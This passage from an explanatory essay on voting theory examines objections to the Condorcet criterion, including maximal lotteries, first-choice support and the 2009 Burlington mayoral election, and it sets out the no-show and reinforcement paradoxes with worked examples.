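| Plurality, approval, score and instant-runoff voting | about 67% |
| Minimax, Nash Lottery and MaxParC | 61% |
| Random ballot and two earlier consensus methods | 57% |

MaxParC did as well as minimax, the only Condorcet method in the comparison, but a majority of the simulated voters typically preferred the results of majoritarian methods. MaxParC also left a lot to chance, giving the most likely winner an average probability of about 65 per cent, compared with 53 per cent under the Nash Lottery.

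Heitzig and Simmons argue that the welfare loss was small compared with the inequality that majority rule causes. In over three-quarters of cases, the gap between the average voter and the worst-off voter under score voting was at least seven times the average utility lost by switching to MaxParC. But this doesn't show how much of that gap MaxParC would close, which anyone weighing the switch would want to know. Real groups have since tried such methods in a laboratory.

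Their 2010 simulations suggest that the number of options matters a lot. With three options and 1,000 voters spread along a line in a bell curve, 71 per cent of voters joined the broadest available agreement, but the resulting lottery achieved only 27 per cent of the possible improvement in total utility over a random ballot. With 24 options, the figures were 92 and 76 per cent. An election with three serious candidates may not include a good compromise. Across all the simulations, the Condorcet winner was the option that most voters preferred to a random ballot only about 44 per cent of the time.

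### Maximal lotteries

Supporters of the Condorcet criterion can also use lotteries when an election has no Condorcet winner. Imagine two players who each secretly pick a candidate. Each player's score is the number of voters who prefer their candidate to the other player's, minus the number who prefer the other player's candidate. If there is a Condorcet winner, both players should always pick that candidate. In a cycle, any predictable choice loses to some other candidate, so the players must choose at random. The best mixture of choices is called a maximal lottery. *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (2026) traces the idea to Kreweras in 1965 and credits Fishburn with the first thorough study, in 1984.

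In Condorcet's 60-voter cycle, A beats B by 6 votes, B beats C by 24 and C beats A by 10. Each candidate's chance of winning the lottery is proportional to the margin between the other two, which gives A 60 per cent, B 25 per cent and C 15 per cent. Against any one candidate, this lottery wins as many votes as it loses on average.

*Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015) proves that this is the only rule that meets two conditions. The first is that if two groups of voters would choose the same lottery separately, they should also choose it together. The second is that adding near-copies of a candidate should not change the other candidates' chances, and the copies should divide that candidate's chance as they would in a contest of their own. No rule that avoids chance can meet both conditions. The original theorem applies to electorates described by the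 fraction of voters with each ranking, and *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) extends it to finite numbers of voters. Brandl and colleagues see the result as one way to settle the dispute between Borda and Condorcet, because the condition on merging groups is characteristic of the Borda count.

Maximal lotteries do not prevent every kind of spoiler. *Distortion in Online Voting* (2026) gives an example in which two out of three voters prefer one candidate to another, so the second has no chance of winning. When a third candidate joins and creates an evenly balanced cycle, each candidate has a one-third chance.

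They also do not share power with minorities. They elect Purple in Election 1 and A in Elections 2 and 3 with certainty, so Guinier's complaint applies to them as much as to any other Condorcet method.

### A second choice that is bad for everyone

The mathematician Scott Garrabrant gives an example in which every voter would prefer a lottery to the Condorcet winner. Three people must either choose one of themselves as leader or have no leader, which Garrabrant calls anarchy. The leader values the result at 1, and the other two value it at 0. Everyone values anarchy at the same small amount, say 0.1. Anarchy beats each possible leader by two votes to one, so it is the Condorcet winner. But a fair draw among the three possible leaders is worth one-third to each person, so all three would prefer it.

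Garrabrant also points out that the rankings would be identical if anarchy were worth 0.9, and then electing it would be right. The Borda count elects anarchy in both cases, because three second places earn 6 points and no leader can get more than 5. Alipour and Goyal's poor shared second choice shows the same weakness, but there the loss is in total utility, whereas here nobody gains. The example should worry anyone who supports compromise candidates because they rank highly, including those who support the Condorcet criterion for that reason.

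Garrabrant's remedy is to compare candidates with lotteries too. Under the lottery Condorcet criterion, a candidate must win with certainty if they would beat every other lottery over the candidates in a head-to-head vote, where voters judge a lottery by its expected utility. This is weaker than the ordinary criterion because fewer candidates qualify. For example, Anarchy, with a utility of 0.1, loses to the fair draw by three votes to none.

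In Election 1, Purple passes this test only if *u* is at least 0.5. If *u* is 0.4, for example, the 75 voters who rank Red or Blue first prefer an even chance of Red or Blue, which is worth 0.5 to each of them. In Election 2, A passes whatever *u* is, because 51 voters value A at 1 and no other lottery could give them as much. The same is true of A in Election 3. Garrabrant's criterion therefore weakens the case for some compromise candidates, and it does not support electing those who lose to a candidate whom a majority ranks first.

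Often no lottery beats every other lottery. In the leadership example, an even draw between the first two people beats the three-way draw by two votes to one, but loses by the same margin to a lottery that gives the second person a 60 per cent chance and the third 40 per cent. That lottery loses to an even draw between the first and third, and so on. Garrabrant proposes treating every possible lottery as a candidate and finding a maximal lottery among them. The result is what Garrabrant calls a maximal lottery-lottery, in which the first draw selects a lottery and that lottery selects the winner.

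In *Open Problem in Voting Theory*, Garrabrant conjectures that a maximal lottery-lottery always exists. He proves it for any finite list of lotteries, such as all those whose probabilities are whole percentages, which would be enough for practical use. An unlimited list is harder because a tiny change in a lottery can turn a voter from a supporter into an opponent, whereas the usual proofs require results to change gradually. One contributor offered a proof of the full conjecture and then withdrew it. Another sketched a proof for a weaker condition, but under that condition a unanimous favourite might win only half the time. A third showed that near-solutions always exist if another unproved conjecture is true.

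### Election 4: everyone prefers the candidate who beats no one

Maximal lotteries themselves can produce a result that every voter would reject:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 33 | A > B > D > C |
| 33 | B > C > D > A |
| 33 | C > A > D > B |

In an election with 99 voters, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 66 to 33. D loses to all three by the same margin and is the Condorcet loser. *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making* (2021) notes that there is only one maximal lottery when the number of voters is odd and nobody is indifferent between candidates. Here, that lottery gives A, B and C a one-third chance each and D none.

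Suppose voters value their four choices, from first to last, at 1, 0.9, 0.8 and 0. The lottery gives each voter an equal chance of getting their first, second or last choice, so it is worth (1 + 0.9 + 0)/3, or about 0.63. D, everyone's third choice, is worth 0.8, so all 99 voters would prefer D to the lottery, even though D beats no other candidate head-to-head. If a third choice were worth only 0.5, they would all prefer the lottery, although their rankings would be the same.

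Heitzig and Simmons's basic method elects D in this case. A random ballot would give A, B and C a one-third chance each, so every voter has a reason to name D as the consensus option. The Borda count puts D last, with 99 points to 165 for each of the others.

The principle that a Condorcet loser should never win excludes D. The Condorcet criterion does not, because Election 4 has no Condorcet winner. This election is a strong argument against treating the principle as absolute, since voters have to decide before they know who will be lucky, and at that point they unanimously prefer D to the lottery. Someone might still defend the principle on the grounds that most voters would be glad after the draw that they hadn't settled for D. If the lottery picks A, for instance, 66 voters are glad and only 33 regret it. But electing D is like buying insurance, which most people don't regret merely because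 their house has not burned down.

### Chance in public elections

Brandl and colleagues acknowledge that choosing a US president by lottery would be highly controversial. They think lotteries are easier to accept when they leave little to chance and when the group votes often. Maximal lotteries leave little to chance because they involve it only when there is no Condorcet winner, whereas a random ballot involves it in nearly every election.

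A bigger problem is that a lottery shares power only over many decisions. Over a hundred small decisions, a group with 49 per cent of the votes can expect to win about half. In a single presidential election, it gets everything or nothing. Heitzig and Simmons largely concede this. They observe that few people would flip a coin to decide which of two newlyweds should run the household, and they recommend their methods mainly for everyday decisions. Saunders thinks the random ballot suits cases with low stakes and high trust, such as friends choosing a restaurant.

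A random ballot can also elect extremists. A candidate with 2 per cent of the vote would have a one in fifty chance of winning. Saunders replies that courts can block unjust policies whoever wins, and that an election could exclude candidates with less than about 10 per cent support. He adds that some people vote for extremists only in protest and might stop if their votes could decide the result. The threshold would help, but it takes power from small minorities, and a dangerous candidate with 15 per cent support would still have a real chance of winning. MaxParC reduces this risk only when voters find someone to agree on, and a committed extremist group can always keep its share of the chance of winning for its own candidate.

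The objections to chance are much weaker when something other than the probability of winning can be divided. Heitzig and Simmons suggest using the same calculations to allocate seats in a parliament, so that a party with a 30 per cent chance of winning would get 30 per cent of the seats. Parties could then gain seats by appealing to each other's voters, without a lottery. Brandl and colleagues make a similar point about budgets and shares of time. But a country that elects one president has no such shares to divide.

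## The case for requiring first-choice support

Most of the critics discussed so far want to help candidates like B and D, whom no voter ranks first. FairVote, an American organisation that campaigns for instant-runoff voting, thinks they should not win and faults the Condorcet criterion for sometimes requiring that they do. Its *RCV Versus Alternative Reforms* (2007) argues that a winner needs a minimum of "core support", meaning voters who rank that candidate first. A Condorcet method could elect someone who would get no votes under plurality, such as Saari's Smith, the second choice of all 100 voters.

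A later FairVote statement, *Alternatives to RCV*, argues that a winner needs significant first-choice support to lead and represent people effectively. On this view, a Condorcet winner should sometimes lose, if that candidate would get little or no support when voters can name only one person.

### Being preferred and being liked

Slatky (2010) makes FairVote's fullest argument in *Why the Condorcet criterion is less important than it seems*. Slatky accepts majority rule between two candidates but denies that it carries over to three. A football team that wins every game is the best team, but a football game has only two sides. In an election, voters consider the whole field, and each candidate competes with several others for the same votes. A majority may prefer the Condorcet winner to each rival only because they dislike that rival more.

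Slatky imagines a strong liberal and a strong conservative with 40 to 50 per cent of the vote each, and a moderate with 10 to 15 per cent. If neither the liberal nor the conservative has a majority and both camps rank the moderate second, the moderate is the Condorcet winner. Slatky suggests that the 80 to 90 per cent who lean to one side might prefer some chance of winning to none. To Slatky, a rule that always favours moderates seems unreasonable, just as one that always favoured extremists would. Voters sometimes want a leader who will move the centre, as Franklin Roosevelt and Ronald Reagan did.

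The point about chances has some merit. As Garrabrant's test showed for Election 1, voters on both wings may prefer an even gamble between their favourites to a compromise they value less than half as much. But instant-runoff voting eliminates the moderate and lets the moderate's supporters choose between the wings, instead of leaving the choice to chance. If those supporters always lean the same way, the other wing never wins.

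The football comparison matters less. *Tournament Elections with Round-Robin Primaries* (2021) defends it by citing tournaments that judge each team on its results against all the others. Slatky is right that voters don't choose between candidates two at a time, but the head-to-head counts come from rankings of the whole field.

First choices are also a poor measure of how much voters like a candidate. Shentrup and Smith, writing on a site that promotes score voting, point out that a voter could love all four candidates or hate all four and still rank them in the same order. A first choice can be a lesser evil, so it doesn't prove that voters like a candidate any more than a second choice does.

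### Burlington, 2009

Slatky's main example is the 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont, a city with three strong parties. The first column below follows RCVis' *2009 Burlington mayoral election*, and the others follow Slatky:

| Candidate | First choices | Three candidates left | Final round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurt Wright, Republican | 2,951 | 3,294 | 4,061 |
| Bob Kiss, Progressive | 2,585 | 2,981 | 4,313 |
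| Andy Montroll, Democrat | 2,063 | 2,554 | eliminated |
| Dan Smith, independent | 1,306 | eliminated | |

Kiss, the incumbent, won. But Montroll would have beaten Kiss by 4,067 to 3,477 and Wright by 4,597 to 3,668, which makes him the Condorcet winner. Subtracting the three-way totals from the head-to-head totals shows what each candidate's voters thought of the other two:

| Voters, with three candidates left | Preferred | Preferred | No preference |
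|---|---|---|---|
| Wright's 3,294 | Montroll, 1,513 | Kiss, 496 | 1,285 |
| Kiss's 2,981 | Montroll, 2,043 | Wright, 374 | 564 |
| Montroll's 2,554 | Kiss, 1,332 | Wright, 767 | 455 |

This real election followed the same pattern as Election 1, with Montroll in Purple's position. Wright's supporters preferred Montroll to Kiss by three to one, but those preferences were never counted because Wright stayed in until the end.

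Slatky thinks Montroll deserved to lose. The incumbent was vulnerable and Montroll's party was strong in the city, yet Montroll had only 29 per cent of the vote with three candidates left. Slatky expects that electing Montroll from third place would have caused a louder outcry than electing Kiss did.

Montroll had a real majority over Kiss, leading him by 590 votes, while Kiss beat Wright by only 252. Of the three contests among these candidates, Montroll's win over Wright is the only one in which the winner had more than half of all the ballots cast. Montroll also wasn't an obscure candidate whom voters ranked second for lack of anyone better known. *IRV Failure In The Real World* (2009) counts 2,062 first choices and 2,630 second choices for him, so just over half of all voters put him in their top two. Wright had 2,949 first choices and 996 second choices.

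Montroll's supposed lack of first-choice support also depended on who else was running. He was the favourite of 2,063 voters in the full field and 2,554 in a field of three. Against Kiss alone, he would have had 4,067 votes without any voter changing their mind. Slatky answers that a Condorcet winner may never get a two-way race, because a candidate with so little support can't deter others from entering. That may be true of campaigns, but it is a weak reason to let Wright's entry decide between Montroll and Kiss when Wright would have lost to either of them.

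### Burlington changes its voting system twice

Burlington voted to repeal instant-runoff voting a year later, on 2 March 2010. *Instant runoff rejected* (Briggs 2010) reports a result of 3,972 to 3,669, with heavy votes for repeal in two wards of the more conservative New North End. Rob Richie of FairVote noted in *Lessons from Burlington* (2010) that the other five wards voted to keep the system. Only 23 per cent of registered voters took part, according to press reports collected in *Burlington VT repeals Instant Runoff Voting*. The city council's president thought people cared far more about Burlington Telecom, another local controversy.

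The repeal is weak evidence that voters wanted the Condorcet winner. The city went back to using a top-two runoff when no candidate reached 40 per cent, and Montroll, who was third in first choices, would have missed that runoff too.

Burlington voters brought back instant-runoff voting for council elections in 2021, by 64 to 36 per cent, according to Ballotpedia. VPIRG's *Ranked Choice Voting is a Popular Success* reports that in 2023, 64.4 per cent voted to extend it to other offices, including mayor. The Vermont General Assembly's *Act No. M-9 (H. 508)* (2023) put that change into effect in May. The city's parties also still compete for office. *Burlington Democrats Officially Nominate Ben Traverse for Mayor* (Calvin, 2026) reports that the Democrats have chosen the council president to run against the Progressive mayor, Emma Mulvaney-Stanak.

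### Whose ballots should count?

Hyman, Otis and colleagues (2023) state the argument more exactly in *A Majority Rule Philosophy for Instant Runoff Voting*. Two of the four work at FairVote. The paper builds on a contrast between core and broad support that it credits to Hill's *Alaska Election Results Show Why Condorcet Is Obsolete* (2022).

Their core support criterion also compares candidates two at a time, but it leaves out some ballots. If a rule ranks X above Y in its final order, X must beat Y after excluding every voter who prefers some third candidate to both, provided that candidate also finished above Y. Voters are not excluded for preferring a candidate who finished below Y.

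Instant-runoff voting placed Kiss first in Burlington, Wright second and Montroll third. The comparisons are then:

- Kiss beats Montroll by 2,981 to 2,554, without Wright's voters.
- Wright beats Montroll by 3,294 to 2,554, without Kiss's voters.
- Kiss beats Wright by 4,313 to 4,061, with Montroll's voters included.

Hyman and colleagues justify leaving voters out by appealing to freedom of association. Members of a party can choose its nominee without interference from supporters of other parties, and the same freedom might let one political camp settle its own contest in a general election. They accept that rankings alone can't show when this argument applies, but they think it applied in Alaska's 2022 special congressional election, where two of the three candidates were Republicans.

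The argument is harder to make for Burlington. Kiss and Montroll belonged to different parties, and their supporters had not agreed to choose a joint candidate. A primary also chooses only a party's nominee, whereas Burlington was electing a mayor who would govern Wright's voters too. Hyman and colleagues support counting the last-placed candidate's voters in Alaska partly because more of those voters had ranked a second candidate. The difference was small in Burlington, where 82 per cent of Montroll's voters and 81 per cent of Kiss's in the three-way count had a preference between the other two candidates.

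They also prove that instant-runoff voting is the only method that meets their criterion. Nobody finishes below the last-placed candidate, so comparisons with that candidate use only first choices. The last-placed candidate must therefore have the fewest first choices, and is the one instant-runoff voting eliminates first. The same reasoning applies to the remaining candidates. The criterion describes the method clearly but is not an independent argument for it, because the final order determines which ballots count in checking that order.

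A small shift in first choices would change the winner of Election 1. Suppose three of Blue's 30 supporters move Purple from second place to first. Purple now has 28 first choices and Blue 27, so Blue drops out and Purple beats Red by 55 to 45. The same 55 voters preferred Purple to Red before the change, but for 30 of them that preference counted only once Blue, their original first choice, had lost support.

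### Does the centre always win?

Slatky treats the Condorcet criterion as a rule that moderates should always win. But the median voter's favourite need not be a moderate, as in Election 2, where A wins despite being at one end of the line. Slatky's example assumes that neither wing has a majority, so the median voter in it is a moderate.

The compromise candidate's party also varies from place to place. It was the Democratic Party in Burlington, but it would be the Republican Party in the Texas election that Foley considers in *Condorcet Voting and the Cornyn-Paxton Race*. Two Republicans, Cornyn and Paxton, face a Democrat, and Foley expects Cornyn to come third on first choices but to beat both of the others head-to-head. Foley adds that James Madison saw in 1823 that a majority may prefer the third-placed candidate to either of the leaders, and so wanted a runoff among the top three instead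 of the top two.

A better argument for first-choice support is that a winner without it may struggle to govern. Accurate Democracy's *Criticisms of Condorcet Rules* warns that voters may rank a little-known candidate between their favourite and their favourite's main rival. That candidate could then win almost by accident and lack the backing to govern. It also suggests that a mayor or president needs a clear sense of direction, which instant-runoff winners might have more often, whereas the chair of a council needs to be good at building agreement. This is plausible, but the paper gives no evidence that leaders with more first choices govern better. The concern about little-known candidates also doesn't fit Burlington well, since Montroll was not an unknown.

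### How many first choices are enough?

A rule requiring first-choice support has to specify how much. *Rob Richie's "proof" of the flawed nature of range voting* quotes Richie's minimum requirement that at least one voter rank the winner first. Condorcet methods, approval voting and score voting can all elect a candidate who fails it. But the requirement would hardly ever matter in a large election, because almost any serious candidate is somebody's favourite.

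Accurate Democracy predicts that requiring 5 or 10 per cent of first choices would work badly. Supporters of a weak candidate would have a reason to abandon that candidate and help their second choice reach the threshold. Candidates would focus on securing a narrow group of loyal voters before seeking wider support. Similar candidates would also hurt each other. With a 20 per cent threshold, Purple qualifies in Election 1, but if a near-copy entered and split Purple's 25 first choices, neither would qualify.

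A first-choice threshold of 5 or 10 per cent would not have excluded Montroll, who had 23 per cent of first choices to Kiss's 29. Only a threshold between 23 and 29 per cent would have excluded Montroll and admitted Kiss, and it is hard to see any reason for choosing one except to get that result.

Instant-runoff voting also sets a minimum level of first-choice support, but it shrinks as more candidates run. If every voter ranks every candidate, the winner must end with more than half of the votes. No elimination can double the winner's total, because the eliminated candidate has fewer votes than the winner. With three candidates, the winner therefore needs more than 25 per cent of first choices. With four, the minimum falls to 12.5 per cent, and with ten it is about 0.2 per cent.

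Shentrup, in *"Pocket size" IRV example refuting Richie's "Core support" theory*, shows what this allows:

| Percentage of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 35 | A > C > D > B |
| 32 | C > D > B > A |
| 17 | B > C > D > A |
| 16 | D > B > C > A |

D drops out first and D's votes go to B, who then has 33 per cent to C's 32. C drops out next, and B beats A by 65 to 35. B started with 17 per cent of first choices, while C, the Condorcet winner, had 32 per cent and would have beaten B by 67 to 33. A defender can reply that B had 33 per cent once D was out of the race. But that counts voters whose real favourite was someone else as first-choice support, and C could make the same kind of claim with A out of the race.

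### Objections that pull in opposite directions

Supporters of first-choice support and supporters of consensus candidates both think the Condorcet criterion can elect the wrong person, but they have different elections in mind:

| Election | Condorcet winner | Choice based on first-choice support | Choice based on consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Purple | Red | Purple |
| 2 | A | A | B |
| 3 | A | A | D |
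| Burlington | Montroll | Kiss | Montroll |

Wherever one side objects to the Condorcet winner, the other side accepts that winner. The alternative is worse by the other side's standard too. Red is the last choice of 30 voters in Election 1, and B and D fail even Richie's one-vote test. (For Burlington, the consensus column assumes the Borda count, which gives Montroll 8,664 points among the three main candidates, Kiss 7,790 and Wright 7,729.)

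Elections 1 and 2 therefore should not count as two objections to the criterion. Red wins Election 1 only if a second place earns less than 0.4 of the points for a first, and B wins Election 2 only if a second place earns more than 0.51, so no scoring rule can elect both. Kondratev and Nesterov cite related proofs that no scoring rule can guarantee both electing a majority's first choice and rejecting a majority's last choice. Plurality guarantees only the first, and the Borda count only the second. Instant-runoff voting guarantees both, but it still elects A in Election 2.

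FairVote itself appeals to consensus when the results allow it. Its *Analyzing Maine's primary results* (2026) praises Hannah Pingree's victory in the Democratic primary for governor because 68 per cent of voters ranked her in their top three and she beat every rival head-to-head, although she had trailed Nirav Shah on first choices, 23 per cent to 27 per cent. Valuing both kinds of support is not contradictory, but they conflicted lower down in the same primary. Rosenman's *A ranked-choice election in Maine* (2026) shows that Shenna Bellows was eliminated before Shah and Troy Jackson, although she would have beaten either of them head-to-head. This mattered a month later, when the party needed a new Senate candidate and news reports were calling Shah the runner-up.

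Critics who count how strongly voters feel can consistently make both objections. They could prefer Red in an election where voters value their second choices little and B in one where voters value them a lot. But they would have no reason to require a minimum number of first choices, since a candidate whom nobody ranks first could still have the highest total.

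## What the criterion costs when the electorate changes

The arguments so far have been about who should win given a fixed set of ballots. We can also judge a voting rule by how its results change when some voters stay home or when two districts count their votes together. The Condorcet criterion does poorly by this standard because it rules out two properties that most people would expect of any sensible rule.

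Election 1 shows how voters can get a worse result by turning up, although the method at fault there is instant-runoff voting. It elects Red, the last choice of Blue's 30 supporters. If six of those supporters had stayed at home, Blue would have had 24 first choices to Purple's 25 and would have dropped out first. Purple would then have beaten Red by 49 to 45.

Peter Fishburn and Steven Brams described this kind of failure in 1983 and called it the no-show paradox. A voter gets a worse result by casting an honest ballot than by not voting. A rule that never allows this satisfies the participation criterion. Condorcet methods avoid the paradox in Election 1, where Purple wins with or without the six voters, but they cannot always avoid it.

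### Moulin's theorem

Moulin (1988), in *Condorcet's Principle Implies the No Show Paradox*, proved that with four or more candidates, every Condorcet method that always names a single winner sometimes violates participation. The original proof used 25 voters. Brandt, Geist and Peters (2016), in *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving*, reduced the number to 12. They also give a version that needs 17 voters but is easier to follow, because voters only ever join. It starts with ten:

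| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 2 | W > X > Z > Y |
| 3 | X > Z > Y > W |
| 3 | Y > W > X > Z |
| 2 | Z > Y > W > X |

Suppose that a Condorcet method satisfies participation and elects W or X here.

1. Two voters join who rank W > X > Y > Z. Joining must not leave them worse off, so the winner is still W or X.
2. If the winner is now W, add three voters who rank W > Y > X > Z. Their favourite was already winning, so W must still win. But Y now beats each of the others by 8 to 7, and the Condorcet criterion requires Y.
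3. If the winner after step 1 is X, add five voters who rank X > W > Y > Z instead. X must still win. But W now beats X and Y by 9 to 8 and Z by 12 to 5, so the criterion requires W.

Both cases lead to a contradiction. If the method elects Y or Z at the start, the same argument works after swapping W with Z and X with Y, because the swap leaves the table unchanged. The argument also holds with extra candidates if everyone ranks them at the bottom.

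Under minimax, which elects the candidate with the smallest worst defeat, this can happen to a single voter. In the ten-voter election, X and Y tie, each with a worst defeat of 7 to 3. Suppose the tie goes to X, and then one more voter joins and ranks W > X > Y > Z. X's defeat by W grows to 8 to 3, while Y's worst defeat narrows to 7 to 4, so Y wins. The new vote doesn't elect W, who still loses to Y by 8 to 3, and it changes the winner from the voter's second choice to their third.

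The theorem holds only for 12 or more voters. Brandt, Geist and Peters used a computer to find a Condorcet method that satisfies participation for four candidates and up to 11 voters. It agrees with minimax in 99.8 per cent of cases, but it is a table with about 1.2 million entries, so few committees would want to adopt it.

A voter has most reason to complain if their favourite was winning and loses because they voted. Minimax never does this to a candidate whom the new voter ranks alone in first place. The extra ballot improves that candidate's result in every contest by one vote, and no rival's worst result can improve by more. This protection doesn't extend to joint favourites if ballots allow ties. *Condorcet's principle and the strong no-show paradoxes*, a 2014 paper, proves that with such ballots and four or more candidates, every Condorcet method can make a candidate lose because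 of a ballot that ranks them joint first.

Even the protection that minimax offers has a price. Holliday (2026), in *The incompatibility of the Condorcet winner and loser criteria with positive involvement*, considers four requirements:

- The rule elects the Condorcet winner if there is one.
- It never elects a Condorcet loser.
- A winning candidate never loses because another voter ranks them first.
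- One extra voter can always break a tie in favour of any of the tied candidates.

No rule that handles five candidates meets all four conditions. The Borda count fails only the first, electing Condorcet winners, and minimax fails only the second, excluding Condorcet losers. In Election 4, for instance, every candidate's worst defeat is 66 to 33, so minimax leaves D, the Condorcet loser, tied for first. Anyone who wants a rule to meet both of these conditions must therefore accept either frequent ties or that voters can sometimes make their favourite lose by voting.

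### When two districts merge

The second property is reinforcement. If two separate groups of voters would each elect the same candidate, they should also elect that candidate together. H. Peyton Young and Arthur Levenglick showed in 1978 that every Condorcet method violates reinforcement, even with only three candidates. Brandt, Dong and Peters (2024), in *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates*, give a short proof with nine voters:

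| District | Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | X > Y > Z |
| First | 2 | Y > Z > X |
| First | 2 | Z > X > Y |
| Second | 2 | X > Z > Y |
| Second | 1 | Z > X > Y |

The votes in the first district form a perfectly balanced cycle, but the method has to elect someone, whom we can call X. X also wins the second district, as the first choice of two of its three voters. But when the districts merge, Z beats both X and Y by 5 to 4.

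The example also works without an exact tie. Suppose the three groups in the first district have 21, 20 and 20 voters, and the two groups in the second have 20 and 10. X now wins the first district outright under both minimax and Black's method, and is still the first choice of two-thirds of voters in the second. But when the districts are combined, Z beats each rival by 50 to 41.

The first district in the nine-voter example consists of two of the trios that Saari thinks should cancel out, so reinforcement raises his earlier dispute with Risse again. But reinforcement also has its own appeal, because even someone with no view about points or places can find it odd that X could win every district and lose overall.

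### Why scoring rules avoid both problems

Scoring rules satisfy both requirements because they add up points. A new voter gives the current winner at least as many points as any candidate they rank lower, so their ballot cannot help a less-preferred candidate overtake the winner. A candidate with the most points in each of two districts also has the most points in total. The same reasoning applies to approval voting and score voting.

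Young proved in 1975 that scoring rules are essentially the only rules that satisfy reinforcement, given that a rule treats all voters alike, treats all candidates alike and never lets a tiny group outweigh an overwhelmingly large one. But no scoring rule satisfies the Condorcet criterion, as five voters are enough to show:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 2 | X > Y > Z |
| 1 | Y > X > Z |
| 1 | Y > Z > X |
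| 1 | Z > X > Y |

X beats Y and Z by 3 to 2 and is the Condorcet winner. X and Y each have two first places, two second places and one last place, so every scoring rule gives them the same total. Condorcet gave an example with 81 voters in which the Condorcet winner loses to a rival under scoring rules. The Condorcet winner beats one rival by 41 to 40 and the other by 60 to 21. But the closer rival has 39 first places and 31 second places, while the Condorcet winner has 31 and 39. The closer rival therefore wins under any scoring rule that gives more points for first place than for second.

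Not every rule that violates the Condorcet criterion has this advantage. Instant-runoff voting recounts the ballots after each elimination, so a voter's effect on the result isn't just a matter of adding points. It violates participation in Election 1, and *The reinforcement axiom under sequential positional rules* lists it, as the Hare rule, among the methods that violate reinforcement. Those who want a winner with strong first-choice support therefore cannot use either paradox to argue for instant-runoff voting over a Condorcet method.

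### Elections with three candidates

Moulin's theorem requires at least four candidates, but many elections have only three serious ones. Brandt, Dong and Peters find that the two paradoxes behave very differently with three candidates.

Every Condorcet method violates reinforcement once there are eight voters. With seven or fewer, a version of minimax with elaborate tie-breaking satisfies it. The eight-voter result came from a SAT solver, a program that searches for a way to satisfy a long list of logical conditions. A readable proof is available only for methods that treat all voters alike. For methods that also treat all candidates alike, five voters are enough to force a violation.

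The no-show paradox, by contrast, is avoidable with three candidates. Moulin showed that minimax then satisfies participation if it breaks ties in a fixed order. Brandt, Dong and Peters later proved that if doubling every group of voters leaves the result unchanged, a Condorcet method can satisfy participation only by choosing from among the minimax winners. (They compare tied results by each voter's favourite among the winners.) Several well-known Condorcet methods agree with minimax with three candidates and so satisfy participation, but Black's method and Copeland's rule do not satisfy it.

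This result helps defenders of the criterion because it means a Condorcet method for a three-way race need not discourage anyone from voting. Holliday and Pacuit reached minimax from a different set of conditions, so there is now more than one reason to prefer it for three candidates.

### How often does the no-show paradox occur?

Brandt, Hofbauer and Strobel (2019), in *Exploring the No-Show Paradox for Condorcet Extensions Using Ehrhart Theory*, estimated how often at least one voter would do better by staying at home. They tested six Condorcet methods under five models of how voters form their preferences. In the random model below, every ranking is equally likely. In the spatial model, voters and candidates have random positions on a square, and voters prefer candidates who are closer to them. The figures are percentages of elections, for whatever number of voters makes the paradox most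 common:

| Method | 4 candidates, worst of five models | 30 candidates, random model | 30 candidates, spatial model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax | 1.0 | 28.0 | 2.3 |
| Black's method | 3.9 | 5.1 | 7.7 |
| Copeland's rule | 7.0 | 31.2 | 4.3 |

The risk is small with four candidates, especially under minimax, and can be serious with 30, but only if voters' rankings have little in common. Brandt, Hofbauer and Strobel also checked 315 sets of real rankings and found the paradox in four, none of them under minimax.

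For any fixed number of candidates, the probability falls towards zero as the electorate grows. This offers limited reassurance because the estimates consider one abstaining voter at a time, and a single voter hardly ever changes the result of a large election, though a group might. In Election 1 under instant-runoff voting, no single voter could have improved the result by abstaining, but six could have done so together.

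A Condorcet method can violate reinforcement only when at least one district has no Condorcet winner. If X is the Condorcet winner in both districts, X beats every rival in each, so X also beats every rival in the merged electorate. How much the problem matters therefore depends on how often cycles occur.

### Can defenders dismiss these requirements?

Darlington starts from a review by Dan Felsenthal that lists five requirements violated by all eight Condorcet methods it covers. Three of the five concern missing or incomplete ballots. Darlington considers these three unimportant as protection against manipulation, because a Condorcet method violates them only if there is a cycle and the voters concerned know how others will vote.

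The claim about cycles is right for minimax, Darlington's preferred method. Suppose Y is the Condorcet winner when everyone votes, but *k* voters who all prefer X to Y stay home. Y led every contest by at least one vote, so Y can now lose a contest by at most *k* − 1. X trailed Y by at least one vote and now trails by at least *k* + 1. X's worst defeat is still larger than Y's, so X cannot win. When there is a Condorcet winner, no group of voters can therefore elect someone they all prefer to that winner by abstaining.

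The claim is wrong for Black's method, another of the eight. Suppose eight people vote:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | Y > X > Z |
| 3 | X > Z > Y |
| 1 | Z > Y > X |

Among eight voters, Y beats X by 5 to 3 but ties with Z, so there is no Condorcet winner and Black's method falls back on the Borda count. X wins with 10 points to Y's 9 and Z's 5. If a ninth voter joins and ranks X > Y > Z, Y beats both rivals by 5 to 4 and is elected as the Condorcet winner. The ninth voter has defeated their own favourite by voting. This reversal required only the tie between Y and Z, since there is no cycle before or after the ninth vote.

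The point about well-informed voters shows only that the paradox would be hard to exploit. The ninth voter is still worse off for having voted, even if they never find out. Darlington accepts that the requirements might also matter as signs of whether a rule chooses good candidates, but would settle that by simulation. In Darlington's simulations, minimax chose the best candidates despite violating all five requirements. That is a fair reply to the worry that these violations indicate a generally poor rule. But the objection to Darlington's two-candidate simulations applies here too, since "best" again means most central. A good average result also does not undo the harm to a voter whose ballot backfired.

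Darlington's defence against the reinforcement paradox is more practical. In one example, minimax elects A in each of two districts because B, C and D form a strong cycle there. The cycles run in opposite directions and cancel out when the districts merge, so someone else wins. Darlington concludes that officials should count votes over the whole area that the winner will serve, as they nearly always do. This removes most of the practical difficulty, since nobody takes office in the separate districts. The result is still odd, though, and the nine-voter example produces it without any opposing cycles.

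### What this means for Elections 2 and 3

The Condorcet criterion conflicts with participation and reinforcement, which are also reasonable requirements, so anyone who defends it has to put it above both. Maximal lotteries avoid the conflict over merging districts, but only by using chance. Little is lost if the method is minimax and there are few candidates, because no-show failures then arise only when there is no Condorcet winner, and in a cycle any result would leave some majority preferring another candidate.

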